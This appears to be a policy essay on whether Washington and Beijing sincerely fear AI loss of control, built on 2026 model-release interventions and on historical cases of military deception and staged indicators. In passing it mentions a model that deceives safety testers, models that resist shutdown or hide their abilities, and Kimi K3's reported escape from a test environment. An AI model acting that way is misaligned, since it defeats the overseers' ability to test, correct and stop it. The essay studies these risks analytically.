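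Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave a congressional committee a similar explanation in July. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", meaning its spread to other people. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required.

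The department relented on terms that also concerned misuse. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and agreed to tell the government about malicious activity. The published terms didn't require the company to show that it could stop the model, or that the model behaved the same way when nobody was testing it. Government testers might use their early access to check these things, but the published terms don't require them to.

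The administration may instead have wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that others had similar suspicions, because nobody had explained why only Anthropic's models received this treatment.

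Within two weeks, the government sought to limit an OpenAI model too. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners for security reasons. A source said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

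OpenAI complied on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. Cybersecurity Dive quoted the company's complaint that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users and from those who defend computer systems. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days late. Kimi K3 came out a week later, so the delay cut GPT-5.6's head start from 20 days to seven.

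This second case counts against the quarrel theory. The administration had no comparable dispute with OpenAI, which had signed a contract to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) treated the request as an answer to whether Anthropic was being singled out. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributed the action against Fable 5 to security fears and described both interventions as a system of prior approval.

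The government treated the two companies differently, however, giving Anthropic a legal order after its launch and OpenAI a request before its own. Timing alone may explain the difference, since officials can't ask a company to delay a product that is already on sale. They might also have been quicker to use force against a company they disliked. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler more or less confirmed this when he said companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they don't use the voluntary process.

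A rough calculation can combine the evidence. Suppose an analyst hears about the order of 12 June and puts the chance that it came mainly from cyber fears at 50%, from the quarrel at 30% and from fear of loss of control at 20%. If the later request to OpenAI was 70% likely under either fear and 20% likely if the quarrel was the real cause, the chances become about 64% for cyber fears, 11% for the quarrel and 25% for fear of loss of control. The analyst then learns that the published terms for restoring the models concern only misuse and security. If such terms were 90% likely under cyber fears, 60% likely under the quarrel and 20% likely under fear of loss of control, the chances become about 83% for cyber fears, 9% for the quarrel and 7% for fear of loss of control.

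OpenAI's delay made fear of losing control of AI a slightly more likely explanation, because it weakened a competing one. The terms of release then made such fear a much less likely explanation. The explanations can overlap, since a real cyber scare could have caused the order while dislike of Anthropic made it harsher. But no plausible mix of those two motives requires officials to have feared that a model would escape human control.

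The delays are also poor evidence of a bluff, because a government that wanted to convince Beijing of its fear would advertise them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* does quote a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But a week later, when Axios reported that OpenAI had a green light, a White House official denied that the government had given permission or had any power to require it, citing the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing. The administration apparently preferred to look relaxed about AI rather than frightened of it. Officials could still be hiding their fear, but the terms they set for Anthropic don't show any.

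Beijing can learn from the events of June 2026 that Washington will hold back its best companies, at least for two or three weeks, when it thinks a model could help foreign hackers. This helps Beijing judge American warnings about cyberattacks, and it shows that Trump's enthusiasm for winning the race has limits.

### What Beijing holds up, and why

Chinese companies have needed official approval for much longer than American ones. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that registration turned into licensing, and that the state can now veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products tell them.

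The review exists largely because language models are hard to censor. An internet company can delete a forbidden article, but nobody knows in advance exactly what a chatbot will write. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* explains that training on a wide range of text makes a model more capable but also more likely to produce something Beijing finds unacceptable. Developers have managed to limit forbidden answers without ruining the models' ability to answer open questions, so the rules may slow them less than outsiders expect.

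The rules still burden AI companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, warned in a filing that it could not be sure regulators would always find it in compliance. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* quotes the company's admission that this could have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences". Zhipu wrote the warning for investors and had no reason to invent a burden that would put them off, so it is good evidence that Beijing will burden a leading AI company for the sake of political control.

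A government's willingness to slow its AI companies with censorship reviews doesn't show that it fears losing control of AI, because censorship reviews and safety tests are meant to catch different problems. A model that deceives its safety testers could still pass a censorship review, and might even be unusually good at working out which answers the reviewers want.

The stage at which the state intervenes is another clue. Lynskey's slides in *LLM History Series* describe the 2023 rules on generative AI as strict about what consumer products may output and largely permissive about how companies train models. A government that feared loss of control would also need to regulate models that only their developers use, since a model can escape before its release. A censor can ignore those models because the public doesn't see their output.

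Beijing already makes companies submit their products for review and wait, so it could add safety tests without the delay and expense of creating an inspection system from nothing. If censors took four weeks to examine a chatbot, other inspectors could spend two of those weeks testing whether it accepted shutdown without adding any delay. A government that feared catastrophe would readily add such a test, so its absence is stronger evidence against that fear than it would be if no review system existed.

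Regulators' interests seem to be widening. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment argues, according to The News International, that Beijing turned its attention in 2026 from what AI says to what it does. That year, the authorities limited the use of OpenClaw in sensitive sectors. OpenClaw is an agent that carries out tasks on a person's own computer. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a short-lived OpenClaw craze that had reached even non-technical Chinese users.

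The limits on OpenClaw guard against what an AI system might do, which makes them more relevant than a list of banned topics. But they slowed users more than developers. An Austrian programmer started OpenClaw, so Beijing was not holding back one of its own leading companies. An institution that lets any program read its files and send messages also has to worry about leaks and hackers, so it would be cautious about OpenClaw even if it were certain that somebody could always turn it off.

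Kimi K3's escape from the British test environment in August was a more direct test (Thorbecke credits the finding to an American group, Frontier Security). In describing how Beijing has responded to such risks, she covers the September safety framework but mentions no order to recall the model, punish Moonshot or delay its successor.

If Beijing did nothing, that is some evidence against strong fear, though weaker than if it had done nothing after an escape on a Chinese network. The incident happened during someone else's test, and a Chinese official could reasonably blame the people who built the test environment. If Moonshot had already released the model for public download, ordering the company to withdraw it would also have achieved little. Regulators could still have made the company explain the incident before it launched another model.

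### The pressure in the other direction

Chinese leaders restrict some uses of AI but are pushing hard for others. The AI+ adoption targets for agents and intelligent devices rise to 90% by 2030. Local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent. According to Thorbecke, Chinese companies put a far larger share of their resources than American companies do into agents, the kind of AI most likely to do something its user didn't ask for.

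How much the targets count against Beijing's professed fear depends on which systems Chinese leaders fear. Suppose an unafraid government would set such targets with probability 0.8. If a frightened government would distrust agents in general and set the targets with probability 0.4, they lower the probability that Beijing's fear is sincere from 30% to 18%. If it would fear only the most advanced systems, see no danger in software that books train tickets, and set the targets with probability 0.7, the probability of sincere fear falls only to 27%.

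The lack of published safety tests is harder to explain in this way. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, counted the Chinese models that launch with safety results and found few. Publishing results takes a company days, and it need not delay the product if the company has already done the tests. Beijing could require publication for the dozen most capable models without endangering its adoption targets. Developers may be sending unpublished results to regulators, but a government that wanted other countries to take AI risks seriously would have reasons to let those countries see some of the results.

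Chinese experts offer an explanation compatible with moderate fear. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, describes a report in which a major state-linked think tank accepted the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely to arrive soon. A government that shared this view would pay for research and leave its companies alone. The newsletter also describes a senior legal scholar who wanted the central government to have authority to pause AI development. His proposal suggests that some people near the centre of the debate want the option, but it isn't evidence that Beijing would use it.

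Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, drew a different conclusion from China's lag behind the United States. He wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried American companies, and suggested that developers might need to speed up so they could "also feel the risks". Huawei sells AI chips, so his advice suits its business. But if officials think as he does, Beijing will not delay anything until a Chinese laboratory has a serious accident of its own, and observers shouldn't expect this index to change before then.

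Beijing may also be more confident that it could respond to an AI disaster. The analyst Lian Jye Su, also cited by The News International, argues that China's central control over infrastructure and business might help it deal with one better than the United States could. A government that believed this would see less need to slow companies in advance. Wang cautioned that neither country seemed ready for a real loss of control.

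### Delays that a government did not choose

Reuters reported in November 2026 that American chip rules and safeguards against copying American models were holding back Z.AI and Moonshot. Those delays may be longer than any Washington imposed on Anthropic, but they are evidence only of what the United States has done to China. Chinese officials have given up nothing voluntarily and would presumably end the delays if they could.

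Imposed delays also make it harder to interpret chosen ones. Suppose a Chinese company can't get enough chips to finish its next model for six months. If Beijing then orders it to pause for five months on safety grounds, the order looks like a large sacrifice but doesn't change the launch date. An American analyst who didn't know about the shortage might give Beijing credit for half a year of restraint.

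Outsiders could also make the opposite mistake. If Beijing did stop a dangerous training run, those who knew about the chip shortage might blame it for the whole delay. To separate the two causes, an observer can compare companies with different chip supplies. A shortage slows the company with the fewest chips most, while a safety order should most affect the one with the most capable model. It would also help to know whether a company that stopped work left its chips idle or Beijing lent them to another company.

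Silence from Beijing would also be hard to interpret. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a Chinese company building a system as powerful as Mythos. In its scenario, officials are torn between their ambitions for AI and their fear for domestic security. When Beijing shows no sign of a crackdown, Washington decides not to restrain such models either.

If Beijing did act, it might only limit access from abroad, and its motive could then be much the same as Washington's in June, to keep a valuable tool from foreigners. This would hurt the company and its foreign customers, but the developers could keep training the model and using it however they liked.

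The scenario also shows why a misreading could be dangerous. If American officials took Beijing's silence as proof that it had no fear, they might remove their own precautions. Seeing this, Chinese officials might conclude that American warnings had never been serious.

### What kind of delay would point to loss of control?

Governments with different worries would hold up different parts of a company's work and ask for different things before allowing it to resume.

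| | Fear of cyberattacks | Fear of forbidden speech | Fear of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts the delay | A user gets round safeguards against hacking | A chatbot gives banned answers | A model resists shutdown, hides its abilities or breaks out of a test |
| What has to stop | Access by people the government doesn't trust | Release to the domestic public | Further training and internal use, as well as release |
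| Who may still use the model | Vetted partners at home | The company's own staff | Only people testing it in isolation |
| What ends the delay | Better filters and tighter access | Acceptable answers | Evidence that people can correct and stop the model |

The American delays closely match the first column, and Chinese content reviews match the second. Neither government is known to have ordered a delay that matches the third.

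Washington and Beijing have both had occasions to slow a leading AI company. If the Commerce Department had responded to the July break-in at Hugging Face by making OpenAI stop training similar agents until the company could explain and prevent what had happened, the order would have slowed an American leader, and neither hackers nor a feud would have explained it. An order from Beijing to stop Moonshot's next training run after the Kimi K3 incident would be just as hard to explain as censorship.

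An order restricting an AI company would be stronger evidence that a government fears catastrophe if it also covered the government's own use, because a general who wanted a model for planning operations, or a spy agency that wanted it for breaking into networks, would object to losing it. A government that stopped a company from selling a model while its own agencies kept using it would look more worried about who had the model than about whether anyone could control it.

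Suppose a frightened government has a 30% chance of ordering a halt of the third kind in a given year, and any other government has a 2% chance. An observer who thought it 30% likely that a government's fear was sincere would raise that estimate to 87% after seeing such a halt. A year without one would lower the estimate only to 23%, even if the observer was certain to notice a halt, because most frightened governments would not have found a model alarming enough to order one that year.

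An observer might easily miss such a delay. Millions of people saw Fable 5 disappear, but a company can abandon a training run without telling outsiders. The delays that would reveal most about fear of loss of control are therefore among the hardest to see. A foreign government might have to infer one from a launch that never came, a fall in a data centre's power use, or researchers who suddenly moved to other work, but a technical failure or a shortage of chips could also cause any of these. If observers would notice only a quarter of such halts, seeing none would lower the 30% belief to no lower than 28%.

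## Can a government fake these indicators once it knows they are watched?

Once a government knows that its rival is watching for halted projects or orders that show alarm, it can stage them. Jervis had this problem in mind from the start. CESRAN's *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis* quotes him describing the driving idea of his first book as "why should we believe anything?", and Snyder notes that the book examined how states manipulate indices as well as how they send signals.

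An index may stay reliable only while nobody has a reason to fake it. If a government learns that rivals judge its fear by the budget of its safety institute, it has a new reason to raise the budget, and an observer can't tell which reason led to an increase.

According to its publisher's description, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* is about ways states can influence how others see them without "altering their own major policies", which would require large sacrifices. A government that wants to look frightened of AI therefore has to change only the conduct that its rival can see and trusts as evidence, and doesn't have to restrain its laboratories in general.

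The image may also be true, so a frightened government that takes care over how its fear looks abroad is not thereby a fraud.

### Soldiers on leave

In the first days of June 1967, Israel was preparing to attack Egypt and took steps to hide it. Cynthia Grabo, who spent three decades watching for signs of war as an American intelligence analyst, lists these steps in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). Israel gave the impression that it would rely on diplomacy for the present, announced that its cabinet was discussing only routine matters, and gave several thousand soldiers leave for the weekend of 3–4 June. On Monday morning its aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

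Israel could have made the announcements whatever it intended, but observers had good reason to trust the leave, because an army that is about to attack normally keeps its soldiers with their units. The soldiers really did go on leave, so a spy who followed them home would have found nothing false. The leave was misleading only because, in this case, it didn't indicate peaceful intentions. Israel went without just a few thousand men for a weekend, before an attack that began in the air. It is impossible to say how much the leave contributed. Grabo mostly credits the planning of the Israeli air attack and the Egyptian commanders' failure to disperse or protect their aircraft.

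Jervis drew heavily on the longer British effort to mislead Germany in the Second World War. In an interview with McAlvany (2019), *Does Instant Twitter Diplomacy Change The Game With China, Iran, & North Korea?*, he said that the Allies built up the credibility of various sources over a long period, then used them to convince Hitler that the 1944 landing would come at Calais. Intelligence services commonly judge a source by its record, and the Allies had manufactured these records. A government could do the same with documents about AI. It might let a rival obtain ten minor papers that prove accurate, then add an eleventh with a false account of panic among ministers.

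In Grabo's experience, elaborate deception is rare in peacetime because a state that often lies loses the credibility it needs to deceive. This is a reason not to assume every reassuring act is staged. But she expects deception when great national objectives are at stake, and a government that thinks AI will settle the balance of power may well count AI among them.

### What would staging take?

People often assume that a large deception must fail because too many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that the secret lasts the year is then about 90% if ten people know it, 37% if 100 do, and less than 1% if 500 do.

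But far fewer people may know about a deception than take part in it. During the Korean War the United States planned a fake landing at Kojo and told only its most senior commanders that it was a bluff. The officers who planned the naval bombardment and the carrier strikes thought the landing was real and prepared accordingly. In 1956 Britain's military staff, from the Allied commander-in-chief down, planned the attack on Suez without knowing that Britain and France were colluding with Israel. Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception on whom Grabo relies for both cases, found almost no cases where the victim learned of the deception plan in time.

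The table applies this to the four AI indicators and describes the easiest way to stage each one. The numbers are rough guesses for a large country.

| Indicator | Easiest way to stage it | Who must know | Who must be deceived | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal directive | Issue a real order with a spoken exemption for one laboratory | 10 to 50 leaders and laboratory managers | All the other officials who receive the order | A year or two, until an inspector asks about the exempt laboratory |
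| Personnel decision | Give a worried expert a grand post with no power to stop anything | Fewer than 10 people | The expert and her staff | Months, until she tries to stop something |
| Safety compute | Count ordinary product research as safety work | A few dozen managers | Outsiders, and staff who accept the label | Years, unless outsiders see the records |
| Delay to a national champion | Order a halt to a model that is already late | Fewer than 20 officials and executives | The public and most of the company | Weeks or months, until the model would have been ready |

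The spoken exemption has a precedent. On 5 November 1941 the Japanese navy issued a war plan that described its coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia fully and accurately but left out the attack on Pearl Harbor, which commanders passed on by word of mouth. An American who stole the plan would have had an authentic document and still expected the attacks in the wrong place. A secret order to restrict self-improving AI could also be authentic even if officials had exempted the most important laboratory by word of mouth.

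Appointing an expert without giving her any power is the quickest deception to arrange, because she acts in good faith and will convince the foreigners she meets. But she will also be the first to find out that she has no power.

Relabelling computing power as safety research could go undetected longest, because the category is vague enough that nobody has to lie outright. A government could also run a real safety cluster at a declared site and train its next model at a hidden one. Grabo lists an old military equivalent, in which a garrison keeps up its normal radio traffic after its units have left under radio silence. The hidden site would need chips, electricity and engineers who know what they are working on, so it would be much harder to conceal than relabelling.

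The same is true of a halt in which the company secretly carries on. If 300 researchers and engineers knew, then at the 1% rate the chance of their keeping the secret would be 78% for a month, 22% for six months, and 5% for a year. A long halt is therefore better evidence than a short one, even if the government gives up no more per week, because a fake halt has more time to be exposed.

The rate will differ between countries. Grabo thinks deception is harder for open societies. If so, a year-long American halt would be somewhat better evidence than a Chinese halt that looked the same from outside. Britain's secrecy before Suez suggests that the difference may be small over a few weeks.

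### Should observers publish what they are looking for?

If an observer keeps its indicators secret, a government cannot deliberately fake them, but a sincere government has to guess how to be believed. In 1983 American officials did not know that the KGB was counting cars at the White House and watching for blood drives. They could not have emptied the car park to reassure Moscow, so that indicator was safe from manipulation, whatever its other flaws. But they also did not know that a busy evening at the White House might frighten Moscow, so they could do nothing to prevent it.

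To illustrate when publishing an indicator is worthwhile, suppose again that 30 governments in 100 are sincere. While the indicator is secret, a sincere government displays it with probability 0.4 and a pretender with probability 0.05. An observer who sees it raises their estimate that the government is sincere from 30% to 77%, but only 12 of the 30 sincere governments display it and so benefit.

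If publication raises the probability of displaying the indicator to 0.8 for sincere governments and 0.5 for pretenders, then 24 sincere governments and 35 pretenders display it, and seeing it raises an observer's estimate that a government is sincere only to 41%. If the indicator is so hard to stage that publication raises the pretenders' probability only to 0.1, seeing it still raises the estimate to 77%, and twice as many sincere governments display it as before publication.

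An observer should therefore publish the indicators that a pretender could not afford to copy even after reading about them, such as letting foreign inspectors into the largest laboratories without notice. It should stay quiet about the ones that work only because nobody thinks of staging them. How fast a ministry fills its junior testing posts might be one. (Printing the example makes it slightly less useful.)

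Observers can only partly control whether a government knows which indicators they watch. Any government can already read CSET's 2023 study to learn which costly signals American analysts recommend. A government can also infer what is on a secret list from how observers act on it. If Washington made a small concession every time it saw a certain kind of budget line, Beijing would eventually work out that Washington was looking for it.

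A government that fakes fear without knowing which indicators foreign analysts watch may fake the wrong ones. Jervis wrote in his memoir that even poker, which allows for bluffing, is an inadequate model of international politics, because governments often live in very different worlds and do not realize it. An official might arrange a solemn conference to look frightened, for example, while the foreign analysts he hoped to impress were reading tenders for testing equipment.

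### How could an observer catch a performance?

As a compromise, the observer can publish a long list and check a few items at random. Suppose the list has 20 indicators and the observer checks three. A pretender that had staged ten of them would have an 11% chance of passing all three checks, and one that had staged 15 would have a 40% chance. To reach 72%, it would have to stage 18, which might take more effort than actually being careful. A sincere government will also lack some indicators. One that displayed 16 of the 20 would pass only 49% of the time, so the observer shouldn't treat one failure as proof of pretence.

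One government may control several sources that agree, as the Allies controlled the sources that pointed to Calais. Grabo advises setting aside everything of doubtful origin, assembling what is known to be true or comes from people with no reason to deceive, and judging all other reports against that. For AI, this baseline might consist of chip shipments, electricity use, product launches and the accounts of engineers who have changed jobs.

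She also tells analysts to keep their eyes "on the hardware", because an army has to attack with its forces, whatever its diplomats say. The rule applies less well to AI, because a frightened government may keep buying chips in case its rival breaks a deal. An observer should still ask for an explanation if a government talks of restraint while its leading laboratories keep adding training capacity.

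A government has little time to fake its reaction to an unexpected accident. Officials have to decide within hours whether to stop the model and whom to tell, and the junior staff who carry out the decision have not been coached. The reaction is most revealing if outsiders discovered the accident, because a government could otherwise invent one or choose which real ones to publicise.

Dates can also help identify staging. If a country's spending on shutdown tests grew steadily for three years before any foreign analyst took an interest, staging is a poor explanation. If the spending doubled the month after a foreign think tank recommended it as a sign of good faith, staging is a much better explanation, though a sincere government might also have followed the recommendation.

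Observers have to keep watching after they have been reassured. At the start of August 1968, Soviet forces seemed ready to invade Czechoslovakia, but Moscow reached a shaky political agreement with the Czechoslovak government. American analysts almost immediately put less emphasis on the danger. The Soviet build-up continued, and the invasion began on the night of 20 August. An announced pause in AI development could similarly reassure analysts, who might stop watching the data centres when they most needed to watch them.

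Whaley's findings can also make an observer too suspicious. He concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, however experienced their victims are, and that the same few tricks work again and again. His cases were military operations, many of which lasted only days, so they don't show that a government could deceive a rival about AI for years. Disbelieving everything would also be dangerous. Jervis told McAlvany that in 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state and a sophisticated diplomat, could not see how the end of the North Korean regime would threaten China. Chinese leaders were very worried, and China entered the war.

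Grabo's last remedy is to depend less on judging an adversary correctly. She argues that if the American fleet had dispersed from Pearl Harbor as a routine precaution, it would have survived even though nobody expected the attack. A government unsure whether its rival's fear of AI is sincere can similarly defend its own networks against a runaway foreign model and keep its research teams together during a pause so that they could resume quickly, since both steps are worth taking either way.

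### Does it matter whether the precautions are staged?

Perhaps observers worry too much about sincerity. If a government pauses a dangerous training run for six months only to impress its rival, the unfinished model still can't cause a disaster in that time, and researchers get six months to work on controlling the next one. An institute founded for show may hire people who take their jobs seriously, and their test results will be as accurate as anyone's. On this view, governments should bargain over what their laboratories do and not try to settle whether the professed fear is sincere.

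The argument holds for anything a government can't take back. If a government publishes a better method for making models accept shutdown, laboratories everywhere can use it, whatever the government's motive.

The argument is much less convincing for precautions that are easy to reverse. Israel's army really was less ready on Saturday 3 June 1967, with thousands of soldiers on leave, but this did not help Egypt when Israel attacked on Monday. An AI company might use a six-month halt to buy chips and prepare data. If it then completed a planned twelve-month training run at twice the speed, it would finish on the original date, and the halt would have reduced the risk only if somebody had used the time to make the model safer.

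A secret programme could be more dangerous than an open race. Suppose a country's main AI project has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The government publicly shuts it down but moves 40% of the work to a hidden site, where no outside tester sees it and each unit of work is three times as dangerous. The risk is now 4% × 0.4 × 3, or 4.8%.

A leading country might have a particular reason to fake these indicators. In Slantchev's model in *Feigning Weakness*, a strong state wants its opponent to know its strength during bargaining so that it gets a better deal. But if war follows, it would rather the opponent had thought it weak, because surprise helps it win. It may therefore feign weakness even while bargaining. A government close to a decisive AI system would have a similar reason to look slow and worried, so conspicuous restraint by the leading country deserves closer checking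 than the same restraint by a country far behind.

Belief also matters in situations that an agreement doesn't cover. Two governments can agree on how large a training run may be, but they can't specify what an engineer should do about every strange result. A government that feared catastrophe would want her to stop the model and alert someone, while one that was pretending would want her to stop it only if the rival was likely to hear about it. The less outsiders can see of a laboratory's work, the more they have to rely on what its government believes.

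### What could a sincere government do to be believed?

A government could begin by considering how its conduct looks to its rival. States seldom do this, as Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception*, although a policy meant to reassure a rival fails if the rival doesn't find it reassuring. The Trump administration may have good reasons for refusing to disclose what it tests AI models for, but Beijing sees only that it refuses.

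Inspections persuade most when the rival chooses the laboratory, the day and the records, because a host that chooses can prepare one exemplary site. Few governments would let a rival move freely through their best laboratories, but they might accept neutral inspectors who visited a site chosen at random and reported only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the newest model stopped when told to. The inspectors would also have to talk to the people who run the chips, because they can't yet reliably tell from instruments what kind of work a chip is doing.

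Prompt reports of a government's own accidents, perhaps through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up, would be harder to fake than they look. A government that reported a few harmless accidents and hid the rest could be caught, because its rival will learn of some accidents independently, from journalists, spies or other companies. Suppose Washington found out about ten Chinese accidents this way, and Beijing had already reported nine of them. Beijing would then probably also be reporting most of the accidents Washington hadn't found. Because Beijing can't predict which ten Washington will discover, the only safe way to earn such a record is to report nearly everything.

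Outsiders will mostly discover accidents at companies with customers, so an accident in a secret military laboratory might appear on neither government's list.

Commitments that are hard to undo would look different in the two countries. An American president can quickly cancel a predecessor's executive order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Congress could make reversal slower by passing a law that gave a safety regulator several years of funding and a head whom the president could not dismiss at will. In China the Communist Party can change the law when it needs to, so a Chinese statute would reassure Washington much less. Beijing might offer more reassurance by storing some of its best chips under seals that both governments had fitted. It could break the seals at any time, but Washington would find out.

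Even a frightened government would hesitate to bind itself permanently, because its rival might cheat or the danger might turn out to be smaller than it thought. It could seal the chips for one year and renew only if its rival had sealed some too.
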